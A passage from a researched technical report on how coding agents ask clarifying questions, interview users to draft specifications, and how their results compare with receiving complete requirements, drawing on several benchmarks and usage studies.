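| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about much more than a third of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the models know ordinary engineering practice so well that they fill a gap with the common pattern, even where the task calls for something else. About three in four of the questions Claude Opus 4.6 did ask on these tasks were judged irrelevant.

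These scores overstate how much harm an agent does in ordinary work by not asking. The annotators rejected any gap whose answer an agent could find or plausibly guess, and they dropped tasks that the reference models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking. An agent that guessed the date format would often choose one the shop's owner would accept. The judge also marks a sensible question as irrelevant if it concerns something that isn't on the list, so the precision figures may be too low.

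The same researchers showed that training can improve the questions a model asks. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each one that didn't, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. On 30 tasks per domain that it had not trained on, the model found more gaps and wasted fewer questions. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved its questions on database tasks.

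Other designs write the decision rule into the prompt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the agent rate, before each action, how much the request leaves open. A rating of 0 means the goal settles everything, 0.5 means there is at least one open choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent has to ask when its rating is above a set threshold. The weakness is that the rating comes from the same model that may have overlooked the gap.

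The documentation of OpenClaw, an agent that people can reach through chat apps, reserves questions for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user" and excludes anything the agent can derive from the request, the code or a sensible default. This rule is hard to apply because a sensible default can still be wrong for a particular user, as when the agent leaves out deleted orders that the accountant needs.

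*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether agents ask more readily when a mistake could do more damage, using 69 families of DevOps tasks (deploying and running software) modelled on real incidents. Each family kept the same correct safe action but varied how clearly the instruction stated its intent, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage the action could do. Across five set-ups of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, and cues about possible damage had only a weak effect. If that holds for ordinary coding, an agent is not much more likely to ask who may download the customer list than to ask about the date format, even though a wrong guess about the customer list could do far more harm.

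### Putting the question

An agent can ask by ending its turn with a question in prose. Current products also give the model a question tool, which interrupts the work without ending it. In Claude Code this is AskUserQuestion, and Anthropic's documentation for developers describes what it sends and what comes back. For the export, one call might look like this, slightly simplified:

```
Input from the model
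  question:     "Which orders should the file contain?"
  options:      "All orders that match the filter"
                "Only the orders on this page"
                "Every order in the shop"
  multiSelect:  false

Result for the model
  answers:      "Which orders should the file contain?"
                  = "All orders that match the filter"
```

One call can contain up to four questions, each with two to four options, and the multiSelect field sets whether the user may pick more than one. The program running the agent displays the questions and waits for an answer, indefinitely if necessary. The model then receives the original questions with the label of each chosen option and continues the task. Since the model's options won't always include what the user wants, Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" choice with a text box and return the typed text in place of a label. A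 user may also dismiss the questions and type a general reply, which the model receives instead.

The menu makes answering quick, but the agent writes the options as well as the question. In the example, none of the options mentions deleted orders, so once the owner picks one, both the owner and the agent treat the matter as settled even though the owner hasn't made a decision about deleted orders. The text box helps only if the owner thinks of deleted orders unprompted.

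Other products use much the same form. The tool in Google's Gemini CLI also takes one to four questions, which can be multiple choice, free text or yes/no, according to Gemini CLI's *Ask User Tool*. LangChain, a popular library for building agents, explains such a tool to models in *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, which states that every menu includes an "Other" answer. Trinh and colleagues say Codex and Cursor have interactive modes for clarification. The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) links the research on asking to Codex's plan mode, its approval settings and instructions in AGENTS.md.

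Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and asks questions before it proposes a plan. Anthropic says clarifying questions are especially common there. Claude Code and OpenClaw don't give the question tool to subagents, the helper agents that do parts of a task for the main agent. A subagent that builds the export's query and finds two currencies must therefore guess or report the problem back. If developers limit Claude to a list of tools, it also can't ask questions unless the list includes AskUserQuestion.

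Whether or not an agent offers a menu, it has to ask about the right thing. *ClarEval* (2026) shows how three models responded to a request to "organize" a list of items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and their IDs, and didn't get to the sorting order until its third turn. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted by ID in ascending order.

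In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models notice and ask about missing information, using 419 short programming problems. They deleted one to three necessary facts from each problem and recorded the question that would recover each fact. For instance, "the square of A + B" in one problem could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. In every round, the model had to either ask exactly one question or deliver its code. If the question matched one on the list, a language model judge returned the deleted fact. The study tested plain models, which had no codebase to search.

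Its main score rewards asking the right questions early. A question that recovers a fact at turn i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 at the first turn, 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. Dividing the total by the highest total possible for that number of questions gives a score between 0 and 1. A model that needs two facts and recovers them with the first and third of its three questions scores 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. But a model that recovers one of the two facts with its first question and then stops scores 1, because the highest possible total for one question is also 1. A second score, which falls as the number of rounds moves away from the ideal, is meant to catch models that stop too early.

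Even so, no model exceeded 0.30. The problems needed 1.65 questions on average, and most models asked fewer. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54, GPT-5 asked 0.70, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 when it could reason at length first. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, more than it needed, but many of its questions weren't about the missing facts. Where a problem lacked two facts, the best model asked for both only 8% of the time, which suggests that models would do poorly on a request with six open decisions. GPT-5 solved 41.1% of the problems when it had to ask for the missing facts, compared with 52.5% when it had the complete text.

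The models were better at asking about gaps that a single value would fill. Three of the five models compared asked about every gap in numerical precision. When the gap concerned what belongs to a collection, such as whether the export should include deleted orders, no model asked more than 16.7% of the time. Percentages this round probably come from a handful of cases.

Some of the missed questions may not have been necessary. In one failure shown in the paper, the model had to find the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string. Fang and colleagues had deleted the worked example, which turned ABC into ABCBA. The model produced the equivalent of ABCCBA, and they attribute this to the missing example. But the remaining text still asked for the shortest palindrome, so the model had the information it needed and made a mistake. Two annotators checked each other's deletions, and most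 of them are probably sound, but the benchmark likely counts a few cases as failures where the model had no need to ask.

In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 asked an average of 2.61 questions per bug report. Some were so general that they yielded no information, such as whether anyone knew a workaround. DeepSeek-V2 asked technical questions that the person reporting the bug often couldn't answer. The researchers estimated how much each model learned by comparing numerical representations of its knowledge before and after the exchange. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first, so it learned almost as much from 4 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.

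### Using the answer

All six models in that experiment solved more bugs when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, but fewer than when they had the original report. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score, the two older Claude models about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. The largest relative gain over the summary alone was 74%, which would take a model from 20 bugs solved in a hundred to about 35.

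The absolute scores are less certain. The paper's breakdown by question type implies that Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 62% of the bugs with questions and Qwen 3 Coder about 55%, but a passage in the text gives 41.8% and 46% respectively. For the four older models, the breakdown implies about 40% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 28% for Haiku 3.5, 7% for DeepSeek-V2 and 5% for Llama. Claude Sonnet 4's runs without questions also covered only 100 of the 500 reports, because the model searched so long for the missing details that running all 500 would have cost too much.

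An answer helps only if the agent uses it. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files needed changing, got the answer, and then searched the code until it found the same files itself. It solved 52% of the bugs when it had been given file locations and 55% when it hadn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% with locations and 38% without. The models chose when to ask, so the two groups of bugs may differ in difficulty. But the records of Qwen's runs show it searching for files it had already been told about, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues think it follows a fixed routine for bug reports of this type.

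Coding skill also matters. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 extracted nearly the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the bugs and Haiku 26.8%. Asking questions didn't shorten the work, since Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

Trinh and colleagues saw something similar in Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed database tasks. When the model could ask questions, far fewer of its failures with tools came from stopping before it finished, and far more came from getting something wrong. It asked about only 59% of the gaps, so it probably finished many queries with facts still missing.

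### How often agents ask in ordinary use

The largest set of records, about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *Ask or Assume?* also found more questions on harder tasks. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments or may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode could affect the count.

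Anthropic's finding seems to conflict with that of Baumann and colleagues, who found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of its turns and that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Anthropic counted an interruption when a user stopped Claude while it was working, which happened in about 5% of turns among new users and 9% among experienced ones. Pushback also includes corrections that users type after the agent has finished, so an agent can ask more often than users interrupt it and still ask far less often than they correct it. The definitions don't fully explain the difference, because an agent that asks more often than users interrupt it would be asking in more than 5% of turns, which is still above 3%. The studies also used different samples, and both relied on language models for much of the classifying.

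Only some of Claude's stops were about what the user wanted. According to the same analysis, Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to collect test results or diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to get passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. A choice between approaches can settle a requirement, such as whether large exports arrive by email, or a technical detail the shop's owner has no opinion about, such as which library to use.

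Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that asked least in the tests by Fang and colleagues. Those tests used short puzzles with no codebase, so the effect of the training may be clearer in real projects.

Another Anthropic analysis of Claude Code sessions attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude made the other 30% or so of the decisions about what to do, but the figures don't measure how many of these the user would have made differently.

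## How an agent interviews the user and drafts the specification

In the interview-first workflow, the agent asks questions before it writes any code and puts the answers into a spec. The shop's owner types one sentence about the CSV export, answers questions for a few minutes, and corrects the agent's half-page draft. An agent that instead stops partway through its work to ask a question learns about one gap, and the answer usually stays in the chat.

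### From a one-line brief to a spec

Anthropic recommends this workflow for larger features in its best-practice guide to Claude Code, and supplies a prompt for it. The user adds a brief description of the feature to the prompt, which instructs Claude to interview them using AskUserQuestion, the tool that displays multiple-choice menus. Claude then asks about the technical implementation, the interface, edge cases and trade-offs, including matters the user may not have considered. Once the spec is complete, the user opens a new session and has Claude build the feature from the spec.

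Programmers have published more insistent versions. *How Claude Code's Interview Mode Changed My Workflow* gives one that tells Claude to ask about "literally anything", avoid obvious questions, and keep going until the interview is complete. It predicts 40 or more questions for a big feature. At half a minute each, 40 questions take 20 minutes, which is reasonable for a new billing system but far too long for an export button.

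The brief can be a single sentence, like the request in VelvetShark's *stop prompting claude code let it interview you* for a command-line tool that saves and searches bookmarks. In an existing project, the agent should look at the code and the database before it asks anything, or it will miss gaps such as the shop's two currencies. Anthropic's guide recommends plan mode for this because it lets Claude read files but not change them.

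After the interview, the agent drafts the specification and the user corrects it. In GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the user's main job at this point is to check whether the spec describes what they want and to look for omissions and edge cases the agent missed.

### Why a fresh session writes the code

Anthropic recommends starting a new session because the context window holds the whole conversation, including every file the agent has opened, and the model performs worse as the window fills up. After a long interview, the window also contains options that the owner rejected and answers that the owner later changed. Suppose the owner first picks "only the orders on this page" and, ten questions later, asks for every order that matches the filter. The model then has to work out which answer still applies, whereas a new session starts with only the final version. VelvetShark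 adds that the new session doesn't carry over biases from the interview. Neither source gives measurements, so the advice rests on experience and on the general finding that models become less reliable with longer input.

The new session also tests the document, because the agent that builds the export knows only what the spec contains, as will a colleague who reads it next year. But suppose, for example, that the owner mentions in passing that the accountant's old spreadsheet program garbles accented names, and the interviewing agent doesn't write this down. That agent might have remembered it while coding, but the new one won't know it. The owner should therefore read the draft soon after the interview, while it is still easy to notice what is missing.

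For this reason Anthropic recommends self-contained specs that name the files and interfaces involved, state what is out of scope, and end with a check of the whole feature. For the export, the check could be to log in as a manager, filter the orders, download the file and compare its rows with the page. The advice about files conflicts with the documentation of Spec Kit and OpenSpec, which tells users to keep implementation detail out of the spec. The advice probably differs because some specs stay in use longer than others, and a spec that an agent builds from five minutes later has no time to become outdated.

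### Spec Kit's clarify step

In Spec Kit, the user runs a command that turns a description into a spec. A second command, clarify, looks for gaps in that spec and asks the user about them before the agent plans the work. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* includes clarify in its full procedure for production features but not in the shorter one for smaller features.

The command is a long prompt, and Tessl's *speckit-clarify* reproduces one open-source project's copy of it. The agent checks the spec against ten categories, such as the data model, edge cases, and qualities like performance and security, and marks each one clear, partial or missing. It then prepares at most five questions, leaving out any whose answer would not materially change the code or the tests. If more than five categories remain unresolved, it picks the ones where impact times uncertainty is highest.

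The agent asks one question at a time, and the user either chooses from two to five options or answers in at most five words. For each question the agent recommends an answer, with a reason, and the user can accept it by typing "yes". After every answer, the agent saves the question and answer in a section of the spec called "Clarifications", updates the relevant requirement, and removes any older statement that the answer contradicts. At the end it lists the categories that remain unresolved and recommends whether to go on to planning.

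The export left six decisions open, so at least one would remain after five questions. This matters little if the agent only fails to ask about the date format. A more serious problem is that clarify examines a spec the agent has already drafted. If the agent assumed that the file omits deleted orders and wrote that in the draft, it will find a clear statement there and have no reason to ask. The command also doesn't tell the agent to read the existing code or the database, so the agent may well miss the two currencies too. The owner can add a topic for the questions to focus on, but only if the owner already suspects that something there is unclear.

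### Questions that force a choice

An agent that has to ask questions will ask some useless ones. The table shows one useless question about the export and three better ones.

| Question | Owner's answer | Effect on the spec |
|---|---|---|
| Should the export be secure? | Yes | None |
| Who may download the file: everyone who can open the orders page, or only managers? | Only managers | R4, and a test that the server refuses other staff |
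| The orders page hides deleted orders. Should the file leave them out too, or include them with the status "deleted"? | Include them, because the accountant needs them | R1 and its test change |
| Some orders are in euros. Should the file have a currency column, or convert every total to pounds? | A currency column | R2 gets a sixth column |

Any owner would answer yes to the first question, and the agent would learn nothing from that about what to protect or from whom. Each of the other questions has at least two sensible answers, and each answer leads to different code. An owner writing a spec alone could easily exclude deleted orders, as R1 did earlier, because the orders page excludes them. Here the owner remembered the accountant only because the agent asked about deleted orders and offered both possibilities.

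Telling the agent to avoid obvious questions probably reduces the number of useless ones, but "obvious" is ambiguous. An owner whose accountant imports the file into another program may find it obvious that the date should be written as 2026-04-03, even though the agent has no way of knowing that. A better instruction would be to skip questions that the code already answers or that every owner would answer the same way.

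An agent can also ask too many good questions. In *How Using Claude to Interview You Can Help You Build Skills*, Lema (2026) asked Claude to interview him, got twelve questions back, and answered two. He had more success when Claude guessed first and he corrected it, and he also recommends one question at a time. Spec Kit's recommended answers also give the user a guess to correct. They are easy to accept without thinking, though, and because the "Clarifications" section contains only the final answer, a later reader can't tell whether the owner considered the question.

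### How well agents conduct the interview

*Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, presents SpecBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents find out what a user wants and write it down. It has 50 projects, each a new piece of software with a short request and 80 multiple-choice questions about the design. For a cloud storage service, one question might be how users recover deleted files, with answers ranging from no recovery to a bin that keeps files for a limited time. A language model plays the users, 48 personas who differ in technical experience, priorities, and how clear they are about their goals. Each persona answers the 80 questions in advance, and the benchmark ignores those on which the persona has no strong preference.

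The agent receives the request and a summary of the persona's earlier conversations about other projects. In the first task, it may ask up to five or ten questions, each with four options, and then must predict the persona's answers to all 80. In the second, it asks questions and then writes a spec with nine sections. A panel of language models scores the spec from 1 to 5 for coverage, precision, consistency, readability, and useful ideas the user had not thought of.

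Wang and colleagues tested three products and their own agent, Buddy. Buddy starts with a draft, lists the choices the draft leaves open, and presents each choice to three simulated users that it builds from the earlier conversations. If all three confidently choose the same option, Buddy adopts it. Otherwise it saves the question for the persona. The table shows how often each agent predicted better with up to ten questions than with none, how often it stopped asking before using all its questions in the first task, and the average score of its specs.

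| Agent | Model | Better with up to ten questions than with none | Stopped early | Spec score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddy | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 0% | 4.28 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 1% | 4.24 |
| Cursor CLI | GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 3% | 4.19 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 17% | 3.52 |

Claude Code rarely asks questions in ordinary use, but when instructed to conduct an interview in this test, it almost always used its full allowance. The extra questions did not always help it understand the user. In a fifth of cases, its predictions were no better with up to ten questions than with none, and for Gemini CLI the share was 39%. Part of the difficulty is that a persona may stress simplicity early and later ask for something complicated, or may not understand the question. For example, a user asked about an automated build system might reply "I don't think I use any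 of those things", and the agent would have used up a question and learned almost nothing about the design.

Additional questions brought diminishing returns for the specs and sometimes made them worse. This is some evidence against 40-question interviews, although real projects have constraints and existing code that these projects lack. Gemini CLI's low score may also come from its model, which is older than the others.

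Buddy's specs scored only 0.04 points higher in quality than those of Claude Code, which ran on the same model. Buddy's larger advantage is that it asked the fewest questions when writing specs. But it avoids questions by having language models guess what the user would choose, and the user in the experiment is also a language model. One model probably predicts another's choices better than it would predict a real shop owner's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users remain fundamentally different from real ones. As in most of these experiments, the users also know what they want beforehand, so the experiment can't test whether the questions help anyone decide.

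### What the interview does for the user

Interviews with practitioners provide the only direct evidence on that point. Some practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that drafting a spec with an agent made their own intent clearer. One tool maker said that the "Act of authoring a specification clarifies the objective even to yourself". Another participant reads each draft and asks, "is that what I want?" The agent's questions helped, and so did the draft, which showed participants how the agent had understood them and what they had not yet decided.

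Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* uses the term "unknown known" for something so obvious to the user that they would never write it down, but would recognise on sight. The rule that only managers handle customer addresses might be one. The owner wouldn't think to mention it, but would notice at once if a draft gave every employee the export button. Drafts work less well for things the user has never considered, such as two million rows. A draft may mention them, but the owner has no existing view to compare it with, so a question that explains the consequences is more likely to help.

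Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study revised their specs several times after drafting them, and kept changing their minds as the software took shape. Some who had only a vague idea built a prototype first. A few found it a burden to put their intentions into words.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that specs may help more by making developers state their goals before handing over the work than by giving the agent a document to read. They compare this to cognitive forcing, a technique that requires people to think or act before they accept a machine's output. If they are right, any practice that makes developers plan first, including using the plan modes in Claude Code and Cursor, should bring the same benefit. Their explanation fits the accounts they collected, but so does the simpler one that agents work better with more information.

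To test the idea, they propose giving developers the same tasks under three conditions and repeating the comparison across model versions. The developer writes a spec and gives it to the agent, writes one that the agent never sees, or works without one. If the withheld spec helps about as much as the supplied one, most of the gain comes from stating the goal. If it helps no more than having no spec, the gain comes from the agent having the document.

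The condition with the withheld spec is hard to run because a developer who has just spent half an hour deciding how the export should work will write a better request, and so pass on much of the spec anyway. If the researchers prevent this by fixing the wording of the request, the developer's clearer goals can affect the result only through later corrections. The experiment also needs real people, not simulated users. A fourth condition, in which the agent writes a spec that the developer never reads, would show what the document contributes when nobody has had to think about it.

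### When nobody answers the questions

Something close to that fourth condition already happens. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students in a university course, who each had a week as a pair to build and publish an application of at least 100,000 lines using coding agents. The rules required a dated spec for every part of the system before its code was written. Each spec had to state the purpose, the acceptance criteria and what was out of scope. Agents committed 191 of the 277 specs (69%). Students declared only three as handwritten and did not state the origin of the rest.

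In the recorded sessions, Pinto and colleagues found 27 prompts, from eight projects, that asked an agent to write a spec. The prompts had a median length of 120 words. The shortest was "you can write the spec", and a 66-word prompt in another project asked for a spec for each part of the application. The specs that agents committed had a median length of 677 words. They were better in form than specs with no declared author, as 91% of the agents' specs had acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of the others.

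Only 12% of the specs changed after coding had begun, and 14% entered the project together with the code they were supposed to precede. In a survey of 33 of the students, a third agreed that the spec was truly theirs, and about half agreed that it described the system they had wanted. The study doesn't report how often the agents asked questions. The students had a deadline and a size target that encouraged them to produce as much code as possible, and their instructor ran the survey, so professionals may well behave differently. But the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined show a similar pattern, with only one recorded change for 81.5% of spec files. This figure overstates how often people leave specs alone, because the count loses a file's history when somebody moves the file.

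Suppose the owner types "write a spec for a CSV export of orders" and tells the agent to build it without reading the spec. The spec might look exactly like the one in the earlier example, with five numbered requirements and four acceptance criteria, but the owner has decided only that there should be a CSV file, and the agent has chosen everything else. Anthropic's field guide warns that when a request is too vague, Claude often falls back on industry best practice, which may not suit the task. For example, the agent might leave out the deleted orders, which the accountant needs.

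A guess does more harm in a spec than in code. Tests written from the spec will confirm that the file omits deleted orders, and an agent that extends the export next year will read R1 as the owner's rule and preserve it. If the guess were only in the code, a later agent might ask whether it was intended. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when an agent also reviews the spec, the process no longer has a step where a person decides what the software should do.

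The agent can make that moment easier for the owner. Buddy's drafts separately list the details it assumed and the questions it could not resolve. A draft of the export's spec could likewise start with a short list stating that the file omits deleted orders, only managers can download it, and totals are in mixed currencies. The owner could check the list in a minute. Pinto and colleagues suggest that teachers who let agents draft the specs should ask students to record what they changed in the draft and why. The same record would let a team tell which requirements a person chose and which nobody questioned.

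## How asking compares with having every requirement at the start

Answering an agent's questions takes less effort than writing a complete specification, but the agent may stop asking before it learns everything the user wants. In the bug-fixing experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full report when it asked questions instead. The shortfall is larger when the agent has to build something new, or when the user raises requirements only after seeing the code.

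### Building software for a client who can answer

Li and colleagues built the SWE-Clar benchmark from Upwork jobs to test how well agents question a client before building something new. They started with 122 jobs and kept the 100 whose software could run without the client's accounts and whose results a test could check, which ruled out design work. Each agent gets a folder with starter code that meets none of the client's requirements. It reads the files and questions the simulated client, with no limit on the number of rounds.

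When the agent ends the conversation, Li and colleagues start two runs from the same record of what it has read and heard. In one run the agent builds the software, and private tests decide whether the job passes. In the other it writes no code and answers questions about what the client wants, with 512 questions across the 100 jobs. A language model grades each answer as correct (1 point), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the average is the agent's understanding score. The runs have to be separate because the questions reveal requirements. For example, an agent asked what the export should do with deleted orders learns that deleted orders matter to the client.

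The table shows how nine models did. The cost covers the agent's own calls while it asked questions and wrote code.

| Model | Jobs passed (of 100) | Understanding score | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 76.8% | $1.39 |
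| Kimi K3 | 49 | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 73.2% | $0.10 |

Models that understood the client better generally passed more jobs, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two scores. With only 100 jobs, each pass rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models with similar pass rates is unreliable.

### No answers, some answers, every answer

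To measure how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash on the same 100 jobs under two more conditions. In one, the agent could not contact the client. In the other, it received the complete requirements at the start, but not the private tests.

| Model | Information | Jobs passed | Requirements met | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No contact | 6 | 37.5% | 41.4% |
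| GPT-5.6 Luna | Questions first | 49 | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75 | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No contact | 5 | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Questions first | 39 | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71 | 91.1% | 96.2% |

The share of the gap that questions closed is the gain from asking divided by the gain from having everything:

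- GPT-5.6 Luna: (49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43/69 = 62.3%
- GLM-5.3 Flash: (39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 34/66 = 51.5%

Luna succeeded on 26 more jobs when it had every requirement at the start than when it had to ask (95% confidence interval 14 to 37), and GLM-5.3 Flash succeeded on 32 more (20 to 43). Complete requirements clearly helped both models, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Questions look better if one counts individual requirements instead of whole jobs. By the same arithmetic, they closed 81% of the gap for Luna and 76% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The counts differ because a job passes only if all of its roughly five requirements work. If each requirement had an independent 82.7% chance of working, all five would work 39% of the time. At 93.2%, all five would work 70% of the time. The real pass rates are a little higher, probably because failures cluster in the same hard jobs. An owner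 who can spot and correct one wrong detail after delivery loses less by relying on questions than the job counts suggest. If nobody checks the export, the job count is the better guide.

Luna passed 75 jobs with complete requirements, while GPT-6 Astra passed 67 after asking questions. The difference is within the margin of error, but Luna is far cheaper, so good requirements may make up for a weaker model. The costs in the first table don't include the work of producing those requirements.

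### Where the shortfall comes from

The agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Li and colleagues set no limit on the number of questions, so each agent decided when to stop. But they told the agents to ask focused questions and not to open with a general questionnaire, which may have encouraged short interviews.

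These percentages understate what the agents knew, because a requirement counts as fully disclosed only when the client has stated every part of it that matters. If the shop's owner says that large exports arrive by email but doesn't mention the limit of 50,000 rows, the agent knows most of R5, but R5 doesn't count as fully disclosed. Agents also worked out some details from the files. Luna gave partly correct answers about 44% of all requirements, and its code still passed the tests for about four in five of those. In one job, Luna's answer left out what the program should do when a filter matches nothing, but its code returned an empty result, as the client wanted.

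Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. Of the requirements the client had fully disclosed, the models answered 2.8% to 6.4% incorrectly and another 2.4% to 14.9% only in part. Luna answered about 6 of 201 incorrectly.

Agents more often explained a requirement correctly and then failed to build it, which happened with 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements. In one job, Luna explained that the program should report an error for malformed data and return an empty result for an empty history. But its code first converted its input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into an empty list, so the program never reported the error. Of the requirements Luna failed, it had explained about a third correctly, nearly half partly, and about a fifth wrongly. More questions could have helped with the requirements it explained partly or wrongly, but those it explained correctly needed better coding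 or better tests.

### When the user raises requirements after seeing the code

In SWE-Clar's main test, the client answers every question before coding starts. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, tested agents with a user who raises most requirements while reviewing the code. They chose 25 tasks with many layers of requirements from each of three benchmarks. Each task involves changing an existing project and originally came with complete instructions. A language model that knew those instructions played the user and could search the agent's files after each version.

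They modelled this user on the most common type in Baumann and colleagues' sessions, the "Expert Nitpicker", who writes short messages and cares about exact details. The simulated user opens with a vague request, approves almost any reasonable plan, and then asks for one change at a time. One task was to let a networking library carry several streams of data over a single connection. The user approved the plan with one correction. In later messages it corrected the configuration settings, the names of six counters and the function that opens a stream, and finally asked for a missing method. The shop's owner would be doing the same if they asked for the deleted orders after seeing a finished export, then for a currency column after seeing the next version.

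| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with gradual requirements | Steps | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 86 → 144 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |

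The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks when the requirements arrived gradually, and needed three to four times as many steps. The drops for the others are less certain because each model attempted the tasks only once with full instructions. Sonnet's drop could easily be due to chance. Kimi K2.6 used the fewest extra steps because it usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user had raised the remaining points.

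Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label what went wrong in 287 failed attempts, allowing several labels for each. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, where the agent understood the requirement but wrote incorrect code. Another third were for forgotten requirements, which the user had stated earlier but the agent never built. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which was a flaw in the experiment. In one case, the test called a function with one argument, relying on a built-in list of allowed websites that the user hadn't asked for. The remaining labels, fewer than one in ten, were for new work that broke something already correct.

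Forgetting requirements is the failure most closely tied to a long exchange, though agents can also overlook a line in a complete spec. Technical bugs happen with full instructions too, and even the best model failed half the tasks when given them. The failure labels therefore show what went wrong in an attempt, but not whether it would have failed anyway with every requirement given at the start.

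Gradual disclosure seems to account for only part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the nitpicker with a plainer simulated user, which was simply told to provide the requirements when the agent asked. In the conversation they print, it gave the whole specification in its first message. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user and 22.7% with the nitpicker, compared with 50.7% with the original instructions. The rest of the drop may come from details that the simulated user reworded or left out, or from having to write a plan, save versions and wait for approval. Opus 4.8's score with the nitpicker also rose from 22.7% to 30.7% when GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Claude Opus 4.7.

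### The same instruction in one message or several

An experiment on shorter tasks separates the effect of timing from the effect of wording. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries. One asks for a function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. In the divided version, the user first asks for the function, then mentions that the input is a list of transactions, then that the balance starts at zero, and so on.

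Each of 15 models received the instruction in three forms. The first was the original text. In the second, a simulated user revealed at most one piece of it per message, choosing whichever piece fitted the conversation, such as the answer to a question the model had just asked. The third, a control, put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. If splitting the text had lost information or made it harder to understand, the models would do badly with the list too.

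With the list, the models averaged 95.1% of their score with the original. When the pieces came one at a time, the average score fell by 39%. The table gives the percentage of Python tasks solved by four of the stronger models.

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
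| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |

The drop was larger for database queries, where GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. The scoring even favoured divided instructions. Laban and colleagues explain in the version published in 2026 that a model could answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt, but had only one attempt at a complete instruction.

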